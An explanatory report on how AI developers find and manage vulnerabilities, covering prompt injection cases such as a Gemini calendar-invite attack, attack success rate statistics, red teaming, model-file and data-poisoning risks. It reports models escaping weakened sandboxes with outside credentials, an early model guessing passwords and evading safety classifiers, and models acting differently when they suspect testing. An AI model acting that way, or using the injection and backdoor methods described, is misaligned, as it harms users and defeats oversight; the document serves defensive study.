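# How AI developers and deployers manage the vulnerabilities their own systems create

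## How AI systems create vulnerabilities, and who builds and runs them

Vulnerability management is how organisations find weaknesses in the software they make or run, judge how serious each one is, repair or contain it, and tell the people affected. Security teams developed the practice for ordinary programs, where a weakness is usually a coding mistake that a programmer can find and correct. It suits AI systems less well. Present-day assistants are built on large language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text how to continue or answer the text they receive. No programmer wrote out a model's behaviour, so when it misbehaves there may be no faulty line of code to correct.

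A model alone only produces text. Products add software called a harness, which turns the model's output into actions, such as searching a calendar, running a program, or sending an email. The harness also enforces permissions, which limit the data and actions available to the model. A model that takes several such actions in a row to finish a task is called an agent. Together, the model and harness can create vulnerabilities in themselves, in other systems that their permissions let them reach, and in any code they write.

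### Weaknesses in the model

In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that a model reads, and the model follows them. Security researchers call the injection indirect when the text is in an email, web page or shared document that the user has asked the assistant to deal with. The usual explanation, given in TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites*, is that models cannot distinguish an instruction from the data it applies to. Both arrive as one stream of words, which is also why nobody has yet found a complete fix.

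A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its developer trained it to refuse, such as directions for building a weapon. The attacker is normally the user, who is trying to get around the developer's rules, whereas in an indirect injection the user is the victim.

Training data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker slips examples into the material a developer will train on. The finished model carries the resulting behaviour, perhaps showing it only when a particular phrase appears. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) lists data roles that help show how an outsider could do this. Creators record or label data, hosts store it, aggregators define collections of it (often without storing anything themselves), and data users train on those collections. A host may not know that its pages belong to a dataset.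 A developer who trains on text from across the web therefore depends on the care of many strangers. Sheh and Geappen also count the documents a system fetches while in use as data. On that view, both poisoning before release and indirect injection after release come in through the data supply.

### Weaknesses in what the system can reach

What an attacker gains from manipulating a model depends on the model's permissions. In January 2026, the security company Miggo made public a flaw in Gemini, Google's AI assistant, that involved both manipulation and permissions.

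The attack had three stages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). An attacker sends the target a calendar invitation whose description contains an instruction, in everyday language, to summarise the target's meetings, create a new event and store the summary in that event's description. The instruction has no effect until the user asks Gemini a routine question about their schedule. To answer, Gemini reads all the relevant entries, including the attacker's, and then carries out the planted instruction. The user sees only a harmless reply, which in Miggo's test was something like "it's a free time slot", according to Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026). Under some companies' calendar settings, the attacker can then open the new event and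 read the summary of the user's private meetings.

The attack required Gemini to treat a stranger's text as a request and to have permission both to read private meetings and to create events. Miggo stressed that the planted text looked innocuous, since a user might well ask for such a summary. A filter that looks for suspicious wording would therefore have had little to detect. Miggo also stressed that the text did harm only "when executed with the model tool's permissions", as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*.

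Miggo described the attack as needing no direct user interaction. This is true in that the victim doesn't open a suspicious link, but somebody still has to ask Gemini about the schedule. It is also unclear how many firms the flaw exposed. The Hacker News quoted Miggo as saying that the attacker could see the new event in "many" enterprise configurations, while SiliconANGLE wrote "some".

Google confirmed the finding and put mitigations in place. Researchers had already shown in August 2025 that instructions in calendar invitations or emails could hijack Gemini and give access to a user's emails, location and smart-home devices, as recorded in the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025). Google changed its defences afterwards, but Android Authority reported that Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, said the new method got past them.

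Programming assistants often have permission to run commands on the user's own machine, which is riskier than access to a calendar. In January 2026, The Hacker News also described a critical flaw in one of these assistants, Cursor. It trusted certain commands built into the command line, including those that set environment variables (settings that other programs read when they start). Through an indirect prompt injection, an attacker could change those settings without the user noticing. When the user then approved a familiar command, such as one listing a project's branches, the altered settings would make it run the attacker's code, so the user's approval did not prevent the attack.

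The security firm Praetorian concluded from another case in the same round-up that any field, log, database entry or file that a model can write to could leak data, however tightly the chat window is locked down. The calendar event in the Gemini attack was one such field.

### Weaknesses in the code it writes

The third route creates vulnerabilities outside the AI system. When a coding agent writes a program that someone then uses, any weakness in the program remains after the agent has finished, and attackers can exploit it without interacting with a model.

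The security firm Tenzai tested five coding tools (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Replit and Devin), and The Hacker News summarised the results. The tools were good at avoiding two of the oldest faults in web software: SQL injection, in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command, and cross-site scripting, in which one visitor's input runs as a program in another visitor's browser. They did worse at restricting who may call each function, at business logic (the rules particular to one application, such as who may issue a refund), and at preventing server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests for them. None added a limit on repeated login attempts or protection against other websites sending requests in a logged-in user's name.

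Coding tools may avoid SQL injection more reliably than authorisation flaws because SQL injection looks much the same in every program. An authorisation rule depends on what the application is for, and the tool has to infer the rule if nobody specifies it. Tenzai's Ori David said that the agents consistently left out critical controls "without explicit guidance". These results come from one firm's test of five products at the start of 2026. Coding tools change quickly, so the specific failures may become outdated sooner than the reason for them.

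### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

The terms for problems in AI systems come from several professions, and their meanings overlap. The broadest is *flaw*. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common form for reporting problems with AI, defines a flaw as any conditions or behaviour of an AI system that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit safety or security policy, with or without an attacker. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that someone could exploit, or that could lead to harm in use. *Hazard* means nearly the same. *FLARE-AI* defines both as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and adds that security professionals tend to use "vulnerability" and safety engineers "hazard". An *incident* is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has happened.

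The OECD, an intergovernmental body that works on common terms for regulators, defines an incident more narrowly. Its *Name it to tame it* counts an event as an incident only if an AI system directly or indirectly led to actual harm, meaning injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. If the harm is only potential, the event is a hazard.

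That line is hard to apply. The OECD runs a monitor that classifies events from public reports. Its entry on the Miggo finding, OECD's *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposes Private Calendar Data* (2026), labels it an incident because harm "has occurred as private meeting data could be stolen". But data that could be stolen is a hazard by the OECD's own definition, and the press accounts describe a researchers' test and name no victim. The monitor has conflicting assessments of another Gemini flaw, which reporters called GeminiJack. One assessment in OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) calls it a hazard because Google fixed it before anyone was harmed, while another describes direct harm through leaked company information. A count of AI incidents from such a register is therefore likely to include some vulnerabilities that researchers found before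 they caused harm.

A security flaw does harm only if somebody exploits it, as with the planted invitation, whereas a safety flaw can do harm without an attacker. Sheh and Geappen imagine a system that summarises meetings and puts an invented test result in its summary of a consultation between doctor and patient. The patient may then get the wrong treatment, even though nobody attacked the system. Both kinds of flaw can cause the same damage. Sheh and Geappen's list of failures for the summariser includes releasing content without authorisation, which could result from an injection or from a plain error.

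Three terms from conventional security recur throughout the subject:

- CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public catalogue that gives each known software vulnerability an identifier (the Cursor flaw is CVE-2026-22708), so that everyone discussing it can be sure they mean the same one.
- CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10, and NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* adds the warning that the score is not a measure of risk.
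- Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing it on an agreed schedule, ideally with everyone going public at once, which is the aim that the US cybersecurity agency states in CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*.

The CVE programme uses the word vulnerability more narrowly than people who work on AI often do. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, with a negative effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, and advise against counting behaviour that has no security impact. The invented test result would probably fall outside this definition. Exactly how such rules apply to AI flaws is disputed.

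### Who controls what

Conventional vulnerability disclosure already involves a chain of companies. *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, from CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the usual parties: the person who reports the vulnerability, the vendor of the affected component, the downstream vendors who use that component in their own products, sometimes a third-party coordinator, and the public. The chain is longer for AI. Sheh and Geappen divide it into data, models, programs and infrastructure, each with its own creators or developers, hosts and users. Five parties matter most for working out who can change what.

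| Party | What it does | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains a model and releases it or sells access to it | Training data and methods; what the model refuses; filters on its own service |
| Component supplier | Provides a framework, protocol, connector, dataset or package | The content and default settings of that part; for a connector, which data it passes on |
| Application developer | Builds a product on a model | Choice of model and components; the harness; which actions wait for a person's approval |
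| Deployer | Puts the product to use and sets its permissions | Which staff have it; which mail, calendars and files it can reach |
| User | Works with the product day to day | What to ask; what outside material to hand over; which actions to approve |

One organisation can appear in several rows. In the Gemini case, Google trained the model, built the assistant and runs the calendar, so it could both confirm the report and make any changes needed.

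It can also be unclear who the deployer is. Sheh and Geappen point out that employees sometimes use AI to summarise work emails or meetings without their organisation's approval or knowledge, and that an update can add an AI feature to software people already use, such as the keyboard of a tablet that holds medical records. The employee has in effect become the deployer in the first case, while nobody has consciously taken that role in the second. Sheh and Geappen add that end users tend to carry the most risk while having the least information and the least power to reduce it.

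Companies that host the infrastructure also have some control, though they and their customers may disagree about how much. Researchers at XM Cyber found that someone with minimal permissions in Vertex AI, a Google Cloud service on which firms run their own agents, could take over service accounts with far greater powers. According to The Hacker News, Google's position was that the services were "working as intended", which left customers to check who held those permissions.

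### The office assistant

In this hypothetical case, the roles are spread across separate organisations. A software company, the application developer, sells an office assistant that reads mail and calendars, searches documents and sends mail. Rather than train its own model, the company pays a model developer for access to one through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. It builds the assistant on an open-source agent framework, which supplies the loop of reading, deciding and acting, and uses another company's connector to fetch calendar entries. The volunteers or firms behind the framework and the maker of the connector are component suppliers. A firm with 500 staff deploys the assistant, and its employees are the users.

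The assistant has a vulnerability that lets hidden text in a calendar invitation make it email documents to an outsider. Suppose an employee asks what is on today. The connector fetches the day's entries, including an invitation from a stranger, and the harness passes their text to the model with the employee's question. The model acts on both the question and the hidden text. It outputs a request to search documents, then another to email the stranger with the results attached. The harness carries out both requests because the assistant has permission to search documents and send email.

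This is a security flaw because it depends on an attacker sending the invitation, and it becomes an incident once a document has gone out. The same permissions can also create a safety flaw, which involves no attacker. For example, when an employee asks the assistant to send the minutes to a colleague, it might pick a client with a similar name from the address book and send a confidential document outside the firm.

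In the Gemini attack, one company owned nearly every step, but here control is divided. The model developer can train the model to resist such text but doesn't control which documents the assistant can open. The connector's maker decides whether the model receives descriptions from unknown senders, but may never learn what its customers' products do with them. The software company can make the harness require confirmation before sending mail to an outside address. The deploying firm can limit which documents the assistant can access or remove its permission to send mail, but it can't change the model or the connector.

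## Finding vulnerabilities before and after release

From the day the software company released it, the office assistant could leak documents to the sender of a calendar invitation. To find such a flaw before an attacker does, the company has to look for it. Testers usually start by listing what the system holds, what it reads and what it may do, and then trace every route by which text from an outsider could lead to an action. Security teams call this threat modelling. Next, testers choose attacks, run them and count the successes. Security teams call such deliberate attacks on their own system red teaming. After release, testers watch the system in use and test it again after each change of model, prompt or tool.

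The software company is responsible for most of this work because it chose the model, the connector and the harness. The firm with 500 staff still has to repeat part of it, since only the firm knows which mailboxes and folders it has given the assistant access to.

### Mapping the paths from text to action

The assistant's assets include the firm's documents, mail and calendars. They also include the ability to send mail in an employee's name, which a fraudster might want more than any document. The list of inputs is longer because it includes everything the model reads, not only what the employee types.

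| What the model reads | Who could have written it |
|---|---|
| The employee's question | The employee |
| Incoming mail and attachments | Anyone who has the address |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone who has the address |
| Shared documents | Colleagues, clients, and the authors of any file that staff have saved |
| The connector's descriptions of its own functions | The connector's maker |
| Mail the assistant sent earlier | The assistant, perhaps quoting a stranger |

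The assistant should take instructions only from the employee's question. Each of the five other sources of text could lead to a document search or an outgoing email, so the testers have ten paths to check. Checking whether the connector itself is sound is a separate task. The testers would start with paths that combine the two actions, much as the Gemini attack combined reading private meetings with creating an event. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls such combinations especially dangerous in its system card for Claude Opus 5, the report on the model's tests that it published at release.

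Protecting one entry point to an AI system does little good if another goes untested. In March 2026, Rein Security, which sells security products, examined a major retailer's AI shopping assistant. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, the chat window appeared to have a classifier that kept conversations to shopping. The app's ordinary search field had weaker filtering, and Rein's researchers identified it as the main way in. They said they eventually ran their own code in the systems behind the assistant. Someone who tested only the chat window might have concluded that the filter worked.

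Rein had a commercial interest in the result. It ran the project to show that gateways, which inspect the text going into and out of a model, are not enough, and it recommends tools that monitor what an agent does. It also withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons, so outsiders cannot check the account. The uneven filtering is still the most believable part, because the mistake is easy to make when one team builds the chat and another built the search box years earlier. Rein says it told the retailer about the flaws on March 13 and that they were still there on July 16, 125 days later.

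### Choosing the attacks

Testers who invent all their own attacks tend to test for what they already worry about. Published taxonomies give them a longer list of attacks to try. One is in AI 100-2 E2025, a report by the US standards institute NIST (2025). According to OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), it covers the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which an attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. OWASP, a foundation best known for its list of the most common weaknesses in web applications, publishes similar lists for agents and applications built on language models.

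The software company can turn each of NIST's headings into a question about the office assistant. The first is what an attacker knows. A stranger may have only an employee's email address, while a former employee knows what the confidential folders are called, and a criminal could buy the product and practise on a private copy. The second is what the attacker wants, which may be documents or a false invoice sent by the assistant from a real account. The third is when in the system's life cycle the attack happens. The company can't easily test for poisoned training data, because it enters at the model developer, before the company has anything to attack.

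The testers should also decide beforehand what counts as a successful attack. For the office assistant, a sensible criterion is that an email containing a document reaches an outside address. A model that only mentions the hidden instruction in its answer has behaved oddly, but nothing has left the firm. The testers can check for such emails automatically, on a copy of the system filled with invented documents. They also need to record the model version, the prompt, the tools and the safeguards in force, or nobody will be able to repeat the test later.

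### How to read an attack success rate

Suppose the testers send the assistant 200 invitations with hidden instructions, and in six cases it emails a document to the outside address. The attack success rate is 6 ÷ 200, or 3% per attempt. But a real attacker can send more than one invitation. Each attempt fails with probability 0.97, so if the attempts are independent, meaning that one result doesn't affect the others, 20 in a row fail with probability 0.97^20, or about 0.54. The attacker therefore has about a 46% chance of at least one success. In general, for a success rate p and k independent attempts, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

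The 3% estimate is uncertain. With six successes in 200 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 6.4%. An attacker who tries 20 times has a 20% chance of succeeding at least once at the low end of that range and a 73% chance at the high end.

Now suppose that the company changes the harness, repeats the test and sees no successes at all. The true rate need not be zero. If it is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

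(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 200 clean attempts the bound is 3/200, or 1.5%, and at that rate an attacker with 20 independent tries would still succeed about 26% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean attempts.

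Developers' reports include results on how often attacks against their models succeed. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that all 200 attempted attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed. If the attempts were independent, this rules out a success rate much above 1.5% for similar attacks, but the rate could still be anywhere below that.

### Why attackers break the arithmetic

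The assumption that attempts are independent is usually false for prompt injection, partly because successes cluster. Anthropic used Shade, an attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan, to test Opus 5 as it operated a computer through its screen. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic reports that 0.54% succeeded, all in a single scenario. That is about 15 successes in 200 tries in the weak scenario. With the 0.54% average, the formula gives an attacker with 20 tries a 10% chance of success, but the chance would be about 80% in the weak scenario and close to zero in the others.

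Clustering also shows when testers publish success rates for several numbers of attempts. The table compares some of these rates with the rates we would expect from the single-attempt rate if attempts were independent. The Opus 4.5 figures come from a Gray Swan benchmark reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from Anthropic.

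| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 | 38% |

The real figure is lower in every row because attacks on some scenarios fail however often the attacker tries. But the formula can also underestimate the risk, because it starts from the success rate of a particular set of attacks and an adaptive attacker isn't limited to that set. Such an attacker sees how each attempt failed and changes the next one, so the twentieth try may be much better than the first. Anthropic warns in the Opus 5 card that fixed collections of known attacks can give false confidence for this reason. An attack that works on one customer may also work on every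 other customer of the same product, in which case many attacks may succeed at once.

Other factors favour the defender. Anthropic points out that its test attackers could optimise directly against the scenarios and try many times, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its system and risks detection with each attempt. The 46% for the office assistant is best read as a rough warning that a low success rate per attempt does not mean a low risk overall.

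### What different testers find

Competent tests can produce very different results, as a dispute over Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows. Anthropic commissioned a vendor, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 injection scenarios ten times each against Opus 5 in auto mode, in which a classifier approves actions instead of the user. The vendor recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the independent researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) then reported success rates of 60–80% for his own attack, based on what he called a small sample.

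Both results can be right. By the rule of three, 720 attempts without a success put the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 0.4%. Counting the 72 scenarios as the trials instead raises the bound to about 4%, which is safer because the attempts are clustered by scenario. Either bound applies only to attacks like the vendor's. wunderwuzzi designed a different attack for this target and kept trying until it worked, as a criminal would.

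A developer's own staff can test a model months before anyone else sees it, with the safeguards switched off and on a very large scale. Anthropic generated tens of thousands of transcripts to assess Opus 5's behaviour. Staff are less likely to notice a path that their colleagues forgot when designing the product. Their tests may also cover only the model. Anthropic writes that its Opus 5 assessment focused largely on the model itself and not on products such as Claude Code.

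Hired red teams bring attack skills and tools that most companies lack. One such tool, Shade, combines automated search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and advice from human attackers. But the contract limits what the red team examines and for how long. A software company that hires a red team to attack its assistant's chat window will get a good report on that window but may learn little about vulnerabilities elsewhere in the system.

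Independent researchers choose their own targets, and several of the flaws they found in 2026 were in ordinary code around a model. Two of these flaws would not have shown up in a success rate for the model alone. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) describes one that the firm Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude work in a browser. The extension waited for the user's click before starting certain built-in tasks but didn't check that the click was genuine, so another extension could fake one and have Claude read the user's mail, documents and calendar. TechRadar's *Experts warn Claude Chrome extension could let hackers hijack online browsing* reports that Koi Security found the other in a Claude extension that trusted every site under Anthropic's claude.ai address, including one on which outsiders could run their own code. Anthropic has since patched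 the flaw Koi Security found.

Outside testers miss things too. They normally start only after release, when customers already depend on the product, and they can see little of what happens inside it. They publish the attacks that worked and seldom mention how many failed, so their reports show that a flaw exists but not how often anyone could exploit it. These tendencies come from a handful of cases, and nobody has measured them here. Still, the three kinds of tester seem to miss different enough things that the office assistant's maker would want all of them, along with a way for strangers to report what they find.

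### What developers published in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated May 28, reports that 31.5% of injection attacks against the model in a web browser succeeded before any safeguards were applied. This is the best-known injection figure of the year. VentureBeat compared the disclosures of four developers that spring and found no higher figure, but argued that this was to Anthropic's credit because the others had published nothing comparable.

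The test was a severe one. Professional red-teamers wrote the attacks, and each of 129 web environments allowed ten attempts. Anthropic also chose the environments so that the model would always read the hostile text. The 31.5% is therefore the success rate of expert attacks that have already reached the model, and the share of ordinary browsing sessions that end in a hijack would be far smaller. Anthropic later ran the same 129 environments on newer models, with these results when the models could reason at length before acting (a setting called thinking):

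| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Environments breached at least once | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

Models from one developer thus differed more than thirtyfold on the same test. For the results in the final column, Anthropic had added probes that inspect incoming text for injected instructions and a classifier that blocks dangerous outgoing actions, so an attack had to get past both. Even when no attack succeeds in 129 environments, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of environments where one could.

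Those low rates are for Anthropic's own products. VentureBeat noted that companies buying access to the model through the API don't get the same safeguards. If the office assistant ran on Opus 4.8, its maker would have to build its own protection, starting from the 31.5% rate or an equivalent for mail and calendars that nobody has measured.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. However, Anthropic warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

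Comparing these figures with other developers' is much harder. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 only on connectors and only with attacks it already knew, and reported a robustness score of 0.963, where higher is better. Subtracting that from one gives 3.7%, the same as Opus 5's browser rate, but the two results aren't comparable because Opus 5's rate comes from professionals attacking a browser with ten tries at each environment. VentureBeat found no injection rate for Google's Gemini 3, only a statement that resistance had improved. Meta had tested its protective software rather than a model. On a public set of 97 tasks, two filters together cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%.

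Even one developer's figures are not all comparable. Anthropic reported a browser rate without safeguards of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 and later 31.5% for Opus 4.8. The increase doesn't show that the newer model is more vulnerable, because the earlier test used an automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment and the later one used professional red-teamers with ten. Within the later test, the rate without safeguards fell from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8. The rate for Opus 4.8 with safeguards also differs between documents. VentureBeat took 0.5% from the May card, while the Opus 5 card gives 0.08%, presumably because Anthropic had changed the safeguards in between.

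Gray Swan built the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, the closest thing to a common measure, with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and several developers. It contains 1,130 attacks from a public competition. Anthropic reports that an attacker given 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5, compared with 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and tested Claude without extra safeguards. The rival models may have had theirs on, which would, if anything, have put Claude at a disadvantage. Anthropic excluded Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from direct comparison because the competition's participants had developed the attacks partly on that model. Because the attacks are fixed, the benchmark does not measure how Opus 5 would fare against an attacker who adapts to it. In *FrontierBreach*, the security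 vendor PromptArmor claims that its own benchmark has succeeded against leading models from every provider.

Buyers can act on this before a standard exists. VentureBeat advises them to ask each supplier for a rate for the relevant use, with and without safeguards, and for a description of the attacker. It also advises them to then run their own test on the finished system.

### Testing for flaws that need no attacker

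None of these figures would show that the office assistant might send confidential minutes to a client whose name resembles a colleague's. Testers look for safety flaws by giving the system ordinary work in awkward conditions and checking what it does. These conditions might include two similar names in the address book, a document the employee isn't allowed to open, or an instruction that could mean two things.

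Statistics that assume independent trials suit these tests better, because nobody is searching for the weak spot, but showing that errors are rare enough takes many trials. If each of the 500 employees asks the assistant to send ten emails a week, an error rate of one in 10,000 means a misdirected message about every two weeks. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the testers would need 30,000 emails without a mistake.

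Developers also test whether a model will overstep its limits to finish a task. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in deliberately weakened sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to restrict the files and connections a program can reach. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by getting out of the sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

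The Brazilian magazine Exame reported lower rates from Siren, an Anthropic evaluation, in *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models in between 0.6% and 1.6%. These rates aren't directly comparable with Help Net Security's, though both sets fall steeply between versions. Exame adds that the rates do not estimate how often models behave this way in everyday use, and that the models tried to overstep less often when Anthropic spelled out the rules.

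The improvement is harder to trust because Mythos 5.2 and its sister model, Fable 5.2, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict, because a model that recognises a test may act differently during it.

### Watching the system in use and testing it again

Monitoring can catch behavior that test scenarios left out. During internal use of Opus 5, Anthropic's monitoring caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers and network restrictions. In one case, an early version guessed passwords after someone accidentally logged it out of a service. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes other actions that no attacker had asked for. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a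 real website when it shouldn't have, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Any of them would make a reasonable new test for an office assistant.

To catch such behaviour, the software company needs a log of what the model read, which actions it then requested and which of those the harness carried out. A record of the chat alone would include an employee's question about today's meetings and a harmless answer, but not the document search and the email to a stranger in between. A company that learns of a new kind of failure can also search old logs for earlier cases, as Anthropic did when it found the intrusions described in its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

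Any change to a system, including an upgrade, can make earlier test results out of date. OpenAI's connector score fell from 0.998 to 0.963 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and VentureBeat noted that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on coding. Changing a single setting can make attacks less likely to succeed in one use and more likely to succeed in another. According to Anthropic, with thinking switched on, the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 fell from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

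The office assistant's testers should therefore keep their 200 invitations and run them again after every change. They should also add new attacks, because an old set gradually becomes less useful for comparing models. Anthropic retired one benchmark after its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Small differences between runs can also be due to chance. If a new version leaks two documents in 200 attempts and the old one leaked six, the new version may be no safer, because two equally vulnerable versions would differ by four or more in roughly one comparison out of five.

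## Checking the models, data and software that a system is built from

Testers who attack the finished office assistant can still miss a flaw that came with one of its parts. The agent framework, for example, needs many smaller packages, called dependencies, and those need others, called transitive dependencies. If an attacker gets malicious code into one of these packages, the next installation of the framework brings that code into the assistant, where it runs with the assistant's access. The firm with 500 staff could lose its mail through a package that neither the firm nor the software company knew was in the assistant.

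Sheh and Geappen compare the remedy with a food recall. A manufacturer and its suppliers record the source and batch number of each ingredient, so if one batch is contaminated, they can recall only the affected products. Sheh and Geappen's four-part division of the AI supply chain is meant to help buyers work out whom to ask about each component. For programs and infrastructure, it also includes integrators, who set them up and may write the standing instructions that a model receives. The software company is an integrator of the framework and a user of the model. It probably won't be able to trace components beyond the model, because Sheh and Geappen find that most developers of large general models take a "trust us" approach and reveal little about their own suppliers.

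### Model files

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. The assistant's main model runs on the model developer's servers, so the software company never handles those weights. But suppose the document search uses a second, much smaller model, whose weights the company downloaded as a file from a public repository and runs itself. Opening that file could be dangerous even if the model works perfectly.

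PyTorch, a widely used library for training and running models, has traditionally saved weights with pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these can call functions, including ones that run commands on the computer. Loading a file from an untrusted source can therefore run malicious code. PyTorch added a setting called weights_only, which restricts what a file can call, and developers came to rely on it for files they didn't trust. In April 2025 PyTorch's maintainers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a critical flaw in version 2.5.1 and earlier that let a specially made file run code even with the setting on. They fixed it in version 2.6.0. A company using an affected version needed to update PyTorch rather than the model, so it has to keep track of both.

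Developers can also store a model's weights in a format such as safetensors, which holds only arrays of numbers and a description of them, so the file contains nothing to execute. But some models come with their own Python code, and the format of the weights doesn't make that code safe. Scanners can search a pickle file for dangerous function calls, but they find only the patterns their developers thought of.

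Someone other than a model's creator often runs the repository that hosts it, so a buyer also needs to know that the file is the one the creator released. To make this possible to check, the creator can sign the file. A program computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and the creator signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature against the file. A valid signature proves that somebody holding the private key signed exactly this file, but that person may not have been the key's rightful owner, and the file may still be unsafe, for example because the developer unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data before signing it.

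### Poisoned training data

Sheh and Geappen describe two ways for an outsider to get material into a dataset, both from earlier work by Carlini and colleagues. Many large datasets are only lists of web addresses. In split-view poisoning, an attacker finds an address on the list whose domain has expired, registers that domain and puts up new content. The next developer to download the dataset will collect it. In frontrunning, the attacker poses as a legitimate contributor and changes the material before the aggregator collects it, for example by editing an online encyclopedia shortly before someone copies it.

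Earlier studies of data poisoning assumed that attackers controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text, so an attacker would need to supply more poisoned text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch.

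The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data for each combination and trained each version three times, for a total of 72 training runs.

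Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but write normally otherwise. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked on every size of model and raised perplexity by more than 200.

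The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest. The attack worked about as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the poisoned share of the training data was more than twenty times smaller.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other experiments. In one, the researchers resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, training the finished model further on a small dataset, so that it would comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

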